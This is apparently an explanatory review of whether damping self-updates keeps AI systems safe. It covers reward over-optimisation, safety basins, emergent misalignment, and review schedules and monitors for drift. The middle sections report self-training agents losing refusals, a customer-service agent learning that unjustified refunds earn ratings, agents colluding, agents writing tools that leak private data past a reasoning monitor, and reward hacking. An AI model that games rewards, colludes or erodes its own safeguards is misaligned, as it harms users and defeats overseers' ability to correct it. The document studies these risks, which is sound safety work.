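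GSPO with clipping made progress at first but then collapsed, and the final model solved nothing. On an older Qwen model, its final score was 9.3%, compared with 39.0% under the KL limit. *QUATRO* reports similar instability in GSPO when developers raise the learning rate or reuse the same answers for more updates. GSPO can evidently work with other settings, since Li and colleagues list it among the methods behind several recent large models, including Ling-2.6.

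Clipping and the KL limit affected about the same number of tokens, so the gains don't come from restraining more of the model. The KL limit also preserved more variety in the model's choice of words. When Becker and colleagues varied the limit, a tighter one slowed training without changing the final result, while a looser one lowered the success rate, probably because the updates were too large. This is close to a direct test of damping, and the result fits the theory of overshooting.

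### Choosing a step to fit a KL budget

Another approach is to set a KL budget for each update and scale the whole update to fit. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LoGRA*, do this with a single factor α. Before applying an update, they estimate the divergence q that it would cause at full size. An update scaled by α causes about α²q, so for a budget of δ they set

α = √(δ/q)

If the full update would use four times the budget, the rule halves the update. It can also enlarge small updates, up to a cap, so the budget is a target as well as a limit.

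In one experiment, a 1.5-billion-parameter model was trained under four settings, with two runs of each. Between steps 700 and 800, the model solved 70.3% of test problems with no KL control, 71.0% with a small constant KL budget and 71.5% with a budget that shrank over time. It solved only 63.4% with a constant budget ten times as large as the small one, which permits steps about 3.2 times as large. This drop is further evidence that large updates do harm. But the runs without KL control were also stable, so a well-chosen fixed step size may do almost as well as KL control.

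The actual divergence can differ from the budget because the estimate holds only for small steps and covers only a sample of the training text. Becker and colleagues calculate each update to meet their limit exactly, but the network's output can still stray, so they add a penalty that pulls it back.

In *Trust Region Q Adjoint Matching*, Dong, Lee and colleagues (2026) train control policies, not language models, and closely track a limit on how far the policy diverges from its pretrained version. This limit is an anchor because it applies to the total distance from the pretrained policy. They argue that an ordinary penalty isn't enough because a strong learning signal can push the divergence far beyond its target. Their method keeps the divergence within the limit by adjusting, during training, how strongly the policy is pulled back toward the pretrained one.

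Errors in the learned estimate of each action's value make this important. If those errors are at most e, and the policy multiplies probabilities by exp(b × estimated value), Dong and colleagues prove that the errors can shift probabilities by up to

½(exp(2be) − 1)

With e = 0.1, that is 11 percentage points at b = 1 but 86 at b = 5. In one simulated robot task, the success rate of earlier methods without an adaptive limit fell from over 80% to almost zero, while the new method stayed stable. Across 50 tasks from another benchmark, the new method succeeded 68% of the time when learning from recorded data, against 46% for the best alternative.

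### Old data and long answers

Limiting the change in each token's probability can still allow a large change in the probability of a whole answer. If an update makes every token in a 500-token answer 1% more likely, each token's ratio of new to old probability is well within a clipping limit of 20%, but the whole answer becomes about 145 times as likely. Li and colleagues therefore multiply the ratios from the start of the answer up to each token and clip based on the running product. Their method beat GSPO by 6.5 percentage points when a 30-billion-parameter model learned from answers generated by older versions of itself.

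Such old answers are common because developers save time by generating new answers while training continues. This creates a feedback delay, measured in updates. To handle it, *FlashREINFORCE* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares how likely the chosen tokens were under the model version that produced them and under the current one. If the average difference across an answer, or across a whole sequence of an agent's actions, exceeds a threshold, the method discards that entire answer or sequence.

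Discarding only the tokens that have changed most can make training collapse. Hu and colleagues compared this rule with discarding whole sequences, using the same threshold on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Training with whole-sequence filtering remained stable for 2,160 updates. With token filtering, the model reached 51.9% on a mathematics test, then fell to 26.3% by update 1,237, while the training reward fell from 0.18 to 0.01. A discarded token still has an influence because it remains in the text that every later token depends on.

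The whole-sequence filter also helped in a longer experiment that trained on data about four updates old. After nearly 5,900 updates, the model scored 33.7% with the filter and 30.6% without it. The run without the filter didn't collapse, but it stopped improving after about 4,000 updates. In another experiment, a filter that rejected only 0.13% of sequences kept training stable.

In earlier runs, Hu and colleagues tried a much stricter rule, requiring the typical ratio between new and old probabilities to stay between 0.999 and 1.001. This rejected up to 99% of the data, and training collapsed. A tighter limit is therefore not necessarily safer, at least when it works by discarding data.

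All these language-model experiments used tasks whose answers a program can check, mostly in mathematics and code. The reward was therefore close to what the researchers wanted, and the main risk was that training would collapse. The experiments are good evidence that limiting updates prevents collapse, but they hardly test what happens when the reward is wrong.

### When the reward is wrong

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) tested what happens when a language model is optimised against an imperfect reward model. The researchers used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges, because asking people to judge every version of a model would have been too expensive. They trained smaller reward models on the gold model's labels, then optimised a language model against these imperfect copies. The copy's score kept rising, while the gold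 score rose at first and then fell, a pattern called over-optimisation.

In the simplest setup, the language model wrote n answers and the copy picked the best. The gold score then followed

d(a − bd)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and a and b are constants that depend on the reward model. The gold score peaks at d = a/(2b) and is back where it started at twice that distance. Reinforcement learning needed a larger divergence for both the rise and the fall, but the relationship between the two scores was similar.

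Suppose a = 1 and b = 0.1, and each training update moves the model by 0.5 on this scale, always in the same direction. The gold score peaks after 10 updates, and all the gain is gone after 20. With a damping factor of 0.1, the peak comes after 100 updates and the gain is gone after 200, but the best and worst versions are the same.

In the two-answer example, a series of small steps reaches the same model as one large step towards the same reward. If the first answer scores higher only because it flatters the user, the model gives it 52.5% of the time at first, then 73%, then 99.3%, and the reward doesn't indicate when to stop. In real training, smaller steps can follow a somewhat different path because they reduce noise and overshooting, but they still lead towards whatever scores highest.

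Trust regions can make over-optimisation worse by preventing collapse. A collapsed model stops producing usable answers, which is easy to notice, and staff will probably end the run. A stable run can continue for thousands of updates, with the reward rising smoothly long after the true quality has begun to fall.

A KL penalty limits how far training moves a model from its starting point. Gao and colleagues found that, at a given distance, the penalty raised the score from the proxy reward model used in training but did not measurably improve the score from the gold reward model that the proxy imitated. The penalty was useful only as a way to stop earlier, so the developer still had to know how far the model could move before it got worse.

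The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on people's comparisons without a separate reward model, also gets worse at large divergences. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the gold-model design with newer models to study how the safe distance depends on the amount of human feedback. They trained reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, using a 70-billion-parameter model as the gold standard.

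In their theory, the greatest possible gain in true reward is roughly proportional to

√min(ln M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the total KL divergence from the original model. Beyond a K of about ln M, further optimisation mostly exploits the reward model's mistakes. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises ln M only from 6.4 to 12.6. So 500 times as much feedback roughly doubles the useful distance and increases the possible gain by about 40%.

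The measured peaks fitted this slow growth well, and much better than growth in proportion to M or its square root. Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted answers from an existing model and didn't train it further, so the exact formula may not apply to reinforcement learning. But the formula doesn't depend on the number or size of updates, so in this theory, making each update smaller doesn't let a developer optimize any further before the reward becomes misleading.

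New feedback on the model's current behaviour does give more room for optimisation. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) studied several rounds of training with a retrained reward model. Over-optimisation shrank from round to round as the reward model became more accurate, but the improvement levelled off after three rounds, and some over-optimisation always remained. Restarting each round from the original model was the most robust choice, though it left less room for optimisation. As with human review, damping helps here only if the new feedback arrives before the small updates have added up to a large one.

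## Do many small self-updates keep safe behaviour intact?

Keeping each self-update small doesn't keep safe behaviour intact. Small updates in the same direction add up, and a change that is small by one measure can be large by another. In experiments, safety has declined gradually over 200 steps of self-training and has also collapsed after an agent learned the wrong lesson from a single customer.

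### Four measures of the same update

Suppose Cursor retrains Composer and wants to know how much the model has changed. It could measure how far the weights moved, the KL divergence between the old and new outputs, the change on a behavioural test (such as the share of harmful requests the model refuses), or the change in capability. The same update can be small on one of these measures and large on another.

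Distance in weights is the easiest to calculate: square the change in each weight, add up the squares and take the square root. It is also the least informative, because a model is far more sensitive to some combinations of changes than to others. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, express this with a standard approximation. If the original model behaves exactly as its developer wants, a small change in the weights causes

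loss of safe behaviour ≈ ½ ΔᵀFΔ

Here Δ is the list of weight changes, and F, the Fisher information matrix, measures how strongly each combination of changes affects the model's outputs. Suppose a model has a billion weights but its safety depends on only ten directions, all equally sensitive. A change in a random direction then does, on average, a hundred-millionth as much damage as a change of the same length along one of those ten.

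KL divergence avoids this problem because it measures outputs, but the result depends on the prompts it is measured on. Springer and colleagues point out that safety-relevant prompts may be very different from the training prompts. A developer who limits the divergence on coding requests could miss a large shift in how the model answers a request for malware.

A behavioural test is closer to what people care about, but it covers only the questions somebody thought to ask. It can also miss a change that is under way, because a model whose tendency to refuse is weakening may still refuse every time until another answer becomes more likely.

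It is fairer to compare damped and undamped versions when they are equally capable, because capability is the change the developer wants and the other changes can be judged against it. Comparing them after the same number of updates makes damping look better than it is, since the damped version has changed less in every respect.

### How small changes add up

By Pinsker's inequality, an update with a KL divergence of 0.0002 can change any output's probability by at most √(0.0002/2), or one percentage point. Changes in the same direction can add up, so the limit rises to ten points after ten updates and 100 points after 100, at which point it no longer rules out any change. At one update every five hours, Composer would reach 100 updates in about three weeks.

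Rare behaviours can become many times more likely well before that. A divergence of 0.0002 can raise the chance of a harmful action from 1 in 10,000 to about 3.6 in 10,000 in a single update. If every later update raised the chance of the same action as far as that divergence allows, it would reach about 1.1% after ten updates and 70% after a hundred.

Few real updates push so consistently in one direction. If each update moves a probability by one percentage point in a random direction, 100 updates typically move it by only ten points in total, because random changes grow with the square root of the number of updates, while systematic changes grow in proportion to it.

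Real updates are likely to cause both random and systematic changes. Suppose each update moves a model's refusal rate up or down by about a point at random, and also lowers it by a tenth of a point. After 100 updates, the random and systematic changes are each about ten points. After 400, the systematic loss is 40 points, while the random change is about 20.

At a given level of capability, damping doesn't change the systematic loss, just as it didn't change the deviation in an AI's goals, but it does reduce the random part. With α = 0.1, reaching that level takes ten times as many updates, each adding a tenth of the noise, so the total noise falls to about a third of what it was without damping.

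### A safe region with a steep edge

Small updates would be safer if safety held throughout some region of weights and the developer could stay inside it. In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) found such regions, which they called "safety basins", in four open chat models, including versions of Llama and Mistral. They made random changes of increasing size to each model's weights and tested the results on 80 harmful requests. The altered models stayed about as safe as the original up to a certain distance from its weights, and then safety dropped almost all at once. Capability was best at the original weights and declined gradually. They also reported that fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) left safety intact as long as the weights stayed inside the basin.

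In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) found similar basins for mathematics, coding and general knowledge, and found that these basins widen as models get larger. The edges were steep when the researchers scored each answer as right or wrong, but the change was smooth when they measured the probability the model gave to the right text.

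Part of the steepness comes from the scoring, since an answer can change only when a different word becomes the most likely. Chen and colleagues doubt that this fully explains it, because inside the basin the models often rewrote their answers and still got them right. Either way, a developer who tracks the probability of a refusal should notice a problem earlier than one who only counts refusals.

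A more serious problem is that these basins are defined by random changes. For the open model Qwen2.5-7B, Chen and colleagues showed with 99% confidence that changes of one particular size leave safety unaffected in more than 90% of directions. In the worst direction they could find, even a small change ruined every ability they tested. *AsFT* (2025), which proposes a way to keep fine-tuning inside the safety basin, also defines the basin by random directions.

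Fine-tuning falls in between. The safe region was about as wide in the direction of an official Qwen update as in a random direction. That update used data similar to the original data. The region was narrower for fine-tuning on Alpaca, a general set of instructions and answers. After ten steps of training on harmful examples, safety collapsed while the other abilities survived.

Chen and colleagues do prove a guarantee that covers every direction, but it shows how little distance alone can promise. It applies to a model with random noise added to its weights. If the noise has a standard deviation of σ and the noisy model has a safety score of p, then after the weights move a total distance d, the score is at least

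Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For Qwen2.5-7B they found σ = 0.003 and p = 0.9, so the guaranteed score falls to 50% at a distance of about 0.004. The random noise itself, spread over seven billion weights, has a length of about 250. The model can evidently tolerate a random change some 65,000 times as long as the one that brings the guarantee down to 50%. And because d is the distance between the first version and the last, dividing it among more updates doesn't improve the guarantee.

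### Why training can leave the safe region

Fine-tuning on harmless data often damages safety, which would almost never happen if it moved the weights in an effectively random direction. Chen and colleagues cite a case in which one pass through the Alpaca dataset raised a chat model's rate of harmful answers from 5.5% to 31.8%.

Springer and colleagues suggest why safety can degrade even if training starts at right angles to the directions that safety depends on. The best direction for the new task changes as the weights move, which can bend the path towards those sensitive directions. Under their assumptions, the distance travelled in the sensitive directions grows at least with the square of training time. Damage grows with the square of that distance, so it grows at least with the fourth power of time. At the fourth-power rate, one unit of damage after 50 updates becomes 16 units after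 100 and 81 after 150.

The proof assumes infinitely small steps, so it already covers the strongest possible damping. "Time" here means the number of steps multiplied by their size, so with α = 0.1 the same damage would occur after 500, 1,000 and 1,500 updates. Early checks are also misleading because damage grows with the fourth power of time. A developer who tests a quarter of the way through will find less than half a percent of the final damage.

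This theory describes early training, and the evidence for it is incomplete. Experiments on two small models confirmed that safety depends on relatively few directions, but Springer and colleagues didn't test the fourth-power law itself. They also used how far a model's weights moved in the sensitive directions to predict, fairly well, which datasets would make it more harmful. The prediction failed with LoRA, which saves computing resources by training a small add-on instead of the original weights.

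Cleaning the training data may not be enough either. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) found that fine-tuning on harmless data did comparable damage with or without the few examples usually blamed for it, which happen to push against the model's safety training. The models still represented the relevant information, but fine-tuning had disrupted the later layers that turn it into a refusal.

Developers might do better to measure how far a model moves in dangerous directions than how far it moves overall. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) does this by summing a model's drift towards "danger directions" during training. This suits repeated updates because small movements in the same direction add up, but someone has to identify the directions first. Freezing the weights most involved in safety doesn't work reliably, according to the review of earlier attempts in *Safety Subspaces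 are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025).

### Narrow training that causes broad misalignment

A dataset can also change behaviour far outside its own subject. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) recounts the best-known example. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a safety-trained model to write insecure code, and it began giving harmful answers to unrelated messages such as "I am bored". This effect is called emergent misalignment. A coding assistant that learned from its users to cut corners on security might change in the same way, and tests of its code would not reveal the change in its other behaviour.

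Turner and colleagues (2025) later produced the effect with a very small add-on to a model and reported a sharp transition during training, which would be a problem for anyone relying on gradual warning signs. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce this result in *An Emergent Mirage*. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again, and also ran the sequence with risky and safe advice swapped. At intervals they asked the model eight harmless questions, 50 times each, and had another model judge the answers.

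The model did become misaligned, but the sharp transition was not consistent. The direction in which the weights were moving changed suddenly around step 200 of the first phase but not in the later phases, and these signals didn't reliably match the model's behaviour. At first, 40 examples of safe advice seemed to correct the misalignment and even protect the model from further risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when Rao and colleagues made the lengths similar, the protection disappeared.

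So developers can't rely on a visible jump in the weights to warn them, or on a quick fix to last. Damping would still help somewhat if safety collapsed abruptly, because smaller updates give staff a better chance of stopping close to the point of collapse, provided they test every version. Smaller updates don't provide earlier warning, because test results look normal until that point.

### Agents that train themselves

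The experiments above mostly use data that researchers chose. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, studied systems that produce their own updates. One method, Absolute-Zero, has a model invent coding problems, solve them and learn from whether its solutions run correctly. Shao and colleagues applied it to two seven-billion-parameter Qwen models for 200 steps and tested them on 400 harmful requests every ten steps.

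Safety declined gradually throughout, even though the self-generated training data contained nothing openly harmful. Extra safety training afterwards raised one model's share of safe responses only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level. This is the clearest example of small self-updates adding up to a loss of safety. It doesn't prove that self-generated data are worse than other data, since ordinary fine-tuning can cause similar losses. Shao and colleagues also didn't vary the size of the steps.

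The same paper also tested agents that learn by writing notes to themselves. A coding agent built on a 480-billion-parameter Qwen model worked through software problems for three rounds and wrote down strategies based on its experience. It refused 99.4% of requests to write malicious code without the strategies but only 54.4% with them, and its rate of successful harmful responses rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Telling the agent to treat its memories as references rather than rules raised the refusal rate to 66.9%.

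In another test, Shao and colleagues had an agent handle simulated customer service conversations for 100 rounds and gave it ten test questions every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, then suddenly became much less safe. According to the logs, the agent had shortly before refunded a customer who had no good claim and received a high rating. It concluded that refunds earn high ratings. This was one run with only ten questions per test, but the cause is fairly clear from the logs.

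It is unclear how damping would apply to an agent's memories. A developer can apply a tenth of a change in weights, but an agent can't store a tenth of the belief that refunds please customers. Accepting only one in ten new memories would make the agent less likely to store that belief in any given week, but if the memory were accepted, it could still have its full effect.

Changes to how an agent works can cause the same problem. One system searched for a better procedure for coding tasks and settled on combining three attempts into a final answer. This seemingly harmless change reduced refusals of malicious requests from 36.3% to 5.6%, because the combining step favoured detailed answers and so selected working malware over a half-hearted imitation.

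### Rewards that wear away good habits

In *Alignment Tipping Process*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2026) tested whether experience could undo a habit instilled by training. They trained small Qwen models to use a coding tool on mathematics problems, then let them solve easy problems with their weights fixed. Each model's past choices and rewards stayed in its prompt. Using the tool subtracted 0.7 units from the reward, and reasoning without it subtracted 0.2. A correct answer added 1.2 units on an easy problem and 5 on a hard one.

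The model could usually solve easy problems without the tool, which saved half a unit. On hard problems, the tool was worth using if it raised the chance of success by more than ten percentage points. The table shows how the models performed on hard problems before and after five rounds of easy ones. Only the DPO and GRPO versions had received the tool-use training.

| Model | Tool use, before (%) | Tool use, after (%) | Accuracy, before (%) | Accuracy, after (%) |
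|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 45.2 | 24.8 | 54.8 | 50.3 |
| Qwen3-4B with DPO | 59.2 | 28.7 | 62.4 | 49.0 |
| Qwen3-4B with GRPO | 57.3 | 17.2 | 59.2 | 45.2 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 58.6 | 47.1 | 32.5 | 25.5 |

The extra training wore off quickly, and both trained models ended up slightly less accurate than the untrained one. Han and colleagues describe this as a tipping point, but the figures look more like a decline that is levelling off. With GRPO, tool use fell by 15.9 points in the first round, then by 8.9, 5.7, 4.5 and 5.1, whereas in a runaway process the falls would have grown. Avoiding a tool is a mild form of misalignment, so the experiment is better evidence about how fast habits fade than about dangerous behaviour.

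Their second experiment has a real tipping point. Eight agents chose simultaneously whether to collude. The colluders' money grew by 20% if enough agents colluded and shrank by 20% otherwise, while the other agents kept what they had. All eight saw the results and chose again, for three rounds. Collusion spread when success required two or four colluders, but often died out almost completely when success required six or eight.

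Colluding benefits an agent on average if it is more likely than not to succeed. When four colluders are needed, that is the case if each of the other seven agents colludes with a probability above about 36%. Without special training, the agents initially colluded 76.8% of the time. DPO lowered this rate to 57.1%, and GRPO lowered it to 35.7%, almost exactly the threshold. Neither put the group safely below the level at which collusion spreads. As with the bank's default forecasts, damping wouldn't change this tipping point.

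The same article reports a more encouraging result from a bargaining game. Agents trained with DPO to push a price up or down mostly kept to their roles for all six rounds, while untrained agents increasingly abandoned theirs. Trained behaviour can last through further experience, at least for a while, when the rewards don't consistently favour breaking the rules.

### When the weights do not move

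In *SEABENCH*, Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026) tested self-updates more systematically in agents whose weights never change. The agent is a personal assistant with access to a fictional person's email, calendar, finances and health records. In each of 48 sequences, it first does ordinary tasks and may rewrite one part of itself (its instructions, memory or reusable tools) in response to feedback. Rewriting is then switched off, and both the agent and a copy that never changed take a set of safety tests.

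Across three models, the agents that rewrote themselves completed 47.2% of the later tasks, against 35.7% for the unchanged copies. The changed agents also failed 316 of 720 safety tests, while the copies failed none. That zero is misleading because Das and colleagues used a search that repeatedly revised the tasks to find cases where the changed agent failed and its copy didn't. Across all the task versions the search tried, the changed agents failed 1,105 of 3,435 times (32%) and the copies 833 times (24%). This gives a more realistic estimate of the harm, though probably still too high, because the search targeted failures of the changed agents.

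Rewriting tools was riskiest, with failures in 56% of the selected tests, compared with 39% for instructions and 37% for memory. One agent wrote a tool that removed private details only if asked, although the safe default would have been to always remove them. Agents often turned a rule that had worked for one task into a rule for all future tasks. For example, details that belonged in a medical appointment might then appear in a message to an employer.

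The weights of such agents stay the same however much their behaviour changes, so distance in weights can't measure the size of an update. A better measure may be how widely the update applies. By that measure, a note to include the insurance number in every message is a much larger change than a note that one doctor needs it, even if the notes differ by only a few words. Limiting new rules to the task, person or file that prompted them would come closer to damping than accepting a random tenth of them. Das and colleagues didn't test such limits.

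In a test on one model, a monitor that read the agent's written reasoning before its response went out caught 56 of 79 harmful responses and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught about 90% of the failures that came from rewritten instructions or memory, but only 55% of those that came from tools. The reasoning can look harmless when the fault is inside the tool.

### Measuring drift from the first version

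Comparing each version with the last can hide an accumulating change, so a drift measure needs a fixed starting point. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, provide one. They asked Qwen3-8B to improve its answers to 189 problems in coding, mathematics and factual questions, for up to 20 cycles each. Their Goal Drift Index compares every new answer with the first one:

index = 0.38 × change in meaning + 0.29 × change in distribution + 0.21 × change in structure + 0.12 × change in vocabulary

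The process stops if the index passes 0.44. It also stops if an answer breaks all its constraints, if the estimated risk of losing earlier gains becomes too high, or if quality changes by less than 0.01 for three cycles in a row. Average quality rose 18.3% in coding, 16.8% in mathematics and 3.8% on factual questions. All 170 broken constraints were in the factual questions, and more than half were fabrications. The average index stayed between 0.32 and 0.354, and drift rose in the first few cycles and then levelled off.

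The stopping rules are sensible, but the index measures changes in text more than changes in goals. An answer that keeps its meaning but takes a completely different form could score 0.21, nearly half the threshold. An answer on an unrelated subject would typically get only 0.5 for its change in meaning, which adds 0.19 to the index. The index also counts it as drift when a correct answer replaces a wrong one, and it might barely rise when a one-word change makes a safe answer harmful.

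The results are also hard to interpret. Sahoo and colleagues give two conflicting convergence rates, 27.5% and 91.5%, and describe both as 173 of 189 problems. That fraction is 91.5%, but they also write in a caption that most problems didn't converge. They had no comparison group without the safeguards. The model revised its answers in response to prompts while its weights stayed fixed, so they didn't vary the size of an update either.

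### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have varied α while holding total improvement fixed. Without such a study, there is no direct evidence on whether a damped self-updating system is safer than an undamped one of equal ability.

The nearest test comes from Zhang and colleagues' work on emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice, using several schedules that varied the size of the training steps in different ways. They looked for pairs of runs in which one had learned the training data at least as well as the other but remained better aligned. The differences in alignment were small and shrank as they asked more test questions. In most of their experiments, misalignment increased with how well the model had learned the data, and they found no schedule that removed this link.

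This result agrees with the theory, but it comes from the case where damping helps least. The data were harmful throughout, so every step moved the model in the same direction. The schedules also varied the step size within a single round of training, whereas a self-updating system would generate new data after each round.

A direct test would let copies of one model train on their own solutions with α set to 1, 0.3 and 0.1, stop each copy when it reached the same coding score, and compare how often they refused harmful requests. Equal refusal rates would suggest that the updates steadily push the model away from refusing, an effect damping can't remove. If the damped copies refused more often, noise or overshooting would probably have caused part of the drop in refusals. The test would take longer than an ordinary experiment, because the copy with α = 0.1 might need ten times as many rounds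 to reach the same score.

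## How small must updates be for a given review schedule?

The right size for an update depends on how many updates are applied before people check the result and act on it. A review schedule sets when people must evaluate a changed system before it gets further updates or wider use. Simple arithmetic relates update size to the review schedule, whether or not experiments eventually show that damped systems are safer. But doing the arithmetic requires numbers that nobody has measured well, such as how much one update can change a model's behaviour.

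### A budget for drift

If each update changes some measure of behaviour by at most δ, and reviewers would accept a total change of at most B, then at most B/δ updates can go out between reviews. Suppose Composer, Cursor's coding model, refuses 95% of requests to write malware, and reviewers would accept a fall of 5 points. If each update can lower the rate by at most half a point, ten updates fit between reviews. Cursor can ship an update every five hours, so staff would need to review the model every two days. With a weekly review, 33 updates would go out between reviews, and none could lower the rate by more than 0.15 points.

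A developer can't enforce such a small limit by testing each version. A test with 475 malware requests measures a refusal rate of 95% with a standard error of one point, which is small enough to detect a five-point fall. Reducing the error to 0.05 points, a third of the permitted change, would take 190,000 requests.

Alternatively, the developer can limit the KL divergence of each update and use that to bound the change in probabilities. By Pinsker's inequality, a divergence of 0.0000045 guarantees that no probability moves by more than 0.15 percentage points, at least on the kind of prompt where the developer measures the divergence. This limit is less than a four-thousandth of the divergence between a 50/50 and a 60/40 split. If reviews come half as often, the limit falls to a quarter of its previous value.

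The budget also has to cover updates shipped during the review. If a weekly review takes three days and Cursor keeps shipping, up to ten days pass between the version that staff last approved and the next verdict. Cursor ships 48 updates in ten days, so each may use only 0.1 points of the budget. Cursor could avoid this by pausing updates during the review.

Reviewers need a second limit, on total change from a fixed reference version. Without it, the refusal rate could fall by 5 points a week and reach zero after 19 weeks, even if every update passed review.

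### Deviations that grow between reviews

A fixed δ is the wrong assumption for runaway growth. If a deviation may grow by a factor of G before it becomes unacceptable, the number of updates that fit between reviews is

ln G / ln[1 + α(λ − 1)]

rounded down. Suppose reviewers can detect a deviation of half a point and would accept one of 5 points. A deviation just too small to notice at one review then has room to grow tenfold before the next, so G is 10. With the multiplier of 1.5 from the earlier example of runaway growth, 5 updates fit between reviews at α = 1, and 47 fit at α = 0.1. For Composer, that is the difference between a review every day and one every nine or ten days.

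Damping loses its benefit if the developer ships the smaller updates proportionally more often. With one undamped update every five hours, the deviation grows tenfold in about 28 hours. With α = 0.1 and one update every half hour, it does so in less than 24 hours. The damped schedule is slightly worse because the deviation compounds more often, just as a bank account grows faster when the bank adds a tenth of the interest ten times as often.

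Better tests can also allow more updates, but they have to be much longer. Detecting a deviation a tenth as large raises G to 100 and the number of updates at α = 0.1 from 47 to 94. This takes a test about a hundred times as long, because chance errors shrink with the square root of the number of questions. Halving α to 0.05 with the original test allows almost as many updates, 93.

All of this only keeps the deviation tolerable until the next review. To keep it from growing over several reviews, staff must remove at least as much at each review as has accumulated since the last one. If the deviation has grown tenfold, they must remove 90% of it. If they can find and fix only half of it, it must not more than double between reviews. At α = 0.1, that allows 14 updates, or about three days at Cursor's pace.

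### Corrections that arrive late

Sometimes staff know what is wrong but act on old information. Suppose each update removes a share a of the deviation that reviewers saw d updates ago. The deviation x then follows

x(k+1) = x(k) − a·x(k−d)

where k counts the updates. With no delay, a full correction (a = 1) removes the deviation at once. With a delay of one update, the same correction never settles.

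Suppose Composer should ask a clarifying question on 10% of requests, but two consecutive versions ask on 11%. Staff subtract the extra percentage point they saw in the first version, which brings the third to 10%. Their next correction responds to the second version, so they subtract another point and the rate falls to 9%. Each correction is right for the version that prompted it, but staff apply it one version later, so the rate repeats the cycle 11, 11, 10, 9, 9, 10 indefinitely.

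For the swings to die out, a must be above zero and below

2 sin(π / (2(2d + 1)))

In the borderline case, the deviation behaves like the horizontal position of a point moving round a circle of radius 1, turning by an angle θ at each update. Each step is a straight line of length 2 sin(θ/2), perpendicular to the radius through its midpoint. The correction pushes in the direction opposite to the point's position d updates ago. This matches the direction of the step only if that old position lies a quarter turn behind the step's midpoint, so (d + ½)θ = π/2. The correction strength a must then equal the length of the step, which gives the formula for the limit. A full swing takes 4d + 2 updates, or roughly four times the delay.

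The limit is 2 for d = 0, 1 for d = 1 and 0.15 for d = 10. The table applies this limit to a developer whose corrections always arrive a week late.

| Update interval | Delay d, in updates | Limit on a | Total correction per week at the limit | Length of a swing at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 weeks |
| One day | 7 | 0.21 | 1.46 | 30 days |
| Five hours | 34 | 0.046 | 1.53 | 29 days |

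At Cursor's pace, each update must therefore correct less than 5% of the error reviewers saw a week ago. If staff also overcorrect threefold, as in the earlier example of Composer's questions, α must be below about 0.015. Without the delay, any α below 2/3 would have worked. These limits only ensure that the swings eventually die out. To avoid overshooting altogether with d = 34, a must be about 0.011 or less.

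Shipping updates more often barely changes how much correction the system can tolerate in a week. That weekly limit stays below π/2, or about 1.57, however short the update interval. Faster review makes much more difference. If corrections arrived after a day instead of a week, and updates shipped every five hours, each update could correct up to 28% of the deviation.

Delay is more dangerous when the deviation is also growing. Corrections then have to be strong enough to outweigh the growth but weak enough not to cause swings, and with a long delay no strength does both. For a deviation that grows by a factor of 1 + α(λ − 1) per update, a suitable strength exists only if

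α(λ − 1) < 1/d

With λ = 1.5 and d = 34, α must be below 0.059. At α = 0.1, reviewers who respond a week late can't stabilise the system. At α = 0.05 they can, but only if each update corrects between 2.5% and about 3.2% of the deviation the reviewers saw. A developer who doesn't know λ would be unlikely to hit that range.

The best argument for damping against runaway growth is that it can slow the growth enough for delayed corrections to work. This benefit depends on the update interval. If the developer makes updates a tenth as large but ships them ten times as often, the correction delay d, counted in updates, is also ten times as large, and nothing improves.

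Reviewers have alternatives to correcting in proportion to the deviation they saw. They can track corrections that have yet to take effect and subtract them from the next one, if they can predict the effects well. They can also withdraw the faulty version and restore the last approved one, which removes the whole deviation at once but discards any improvements made since.

### Reviewing by date or by amount of change

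A schedule based on dates is easy to staff and easy for outsiders to check, but it doesn't limit how much a model changes between reviews. In an example from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a laboratory triples its computing power in a year and its algorithms become three times as efficient, so its effective compute grows ninefold. At double that rate of progress, it would grow 81-fold. With a review every six months, effective compute would triple between reviews at the first rate and grow ninefold at the second.

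A schedule based on the amount of change adapts to this. If a review is due after every fourfold increase, the first laboratory holds one about every seven and a half months and the second about every four. The reviewers' workload also doubles, and it may exceed their capacity just when the reviews matter most.

A review schedule also depends on the right measure of change. OpenAI's *Updating our preparedness framework* points out that advances in reasoning let the company improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run. A review trigger based on training compute could miss those improvements. An agent that rewrites its own instructions or tools, as in the experiments on personal assistants, could become much less safe without using any training compute.

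Holding a review at whichever trigger comes first covers more cases than using either trigger alone. The trigger based on the amount of change limits how far a fast-moving system can go before a review, and the date catches changes that the measure misses. For Composer, staff could hold a review after a week or once the measured refusal rate falls 3 points, whichever comes first. If the real tolerance is 5 points, this leaves a 2-point margin for chance error in the test.

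A review trigger limits change only if updates stop until the review is over. Otherwise it determines when someone reviews changes that have already happened.

### Anthropic's move from limits to reports

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, used both kinds of trigger. It called for an evaluation after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months to catch improvements from other sources. Anthropic also aimed for evaluations that would give warning at least a sixfold increase in effective compute before a model became dangerous. The drift budget here is multiplicative, so a fourfold interval within a sixfold margin leaves a factor of 1.5 for training that continues during the tests.

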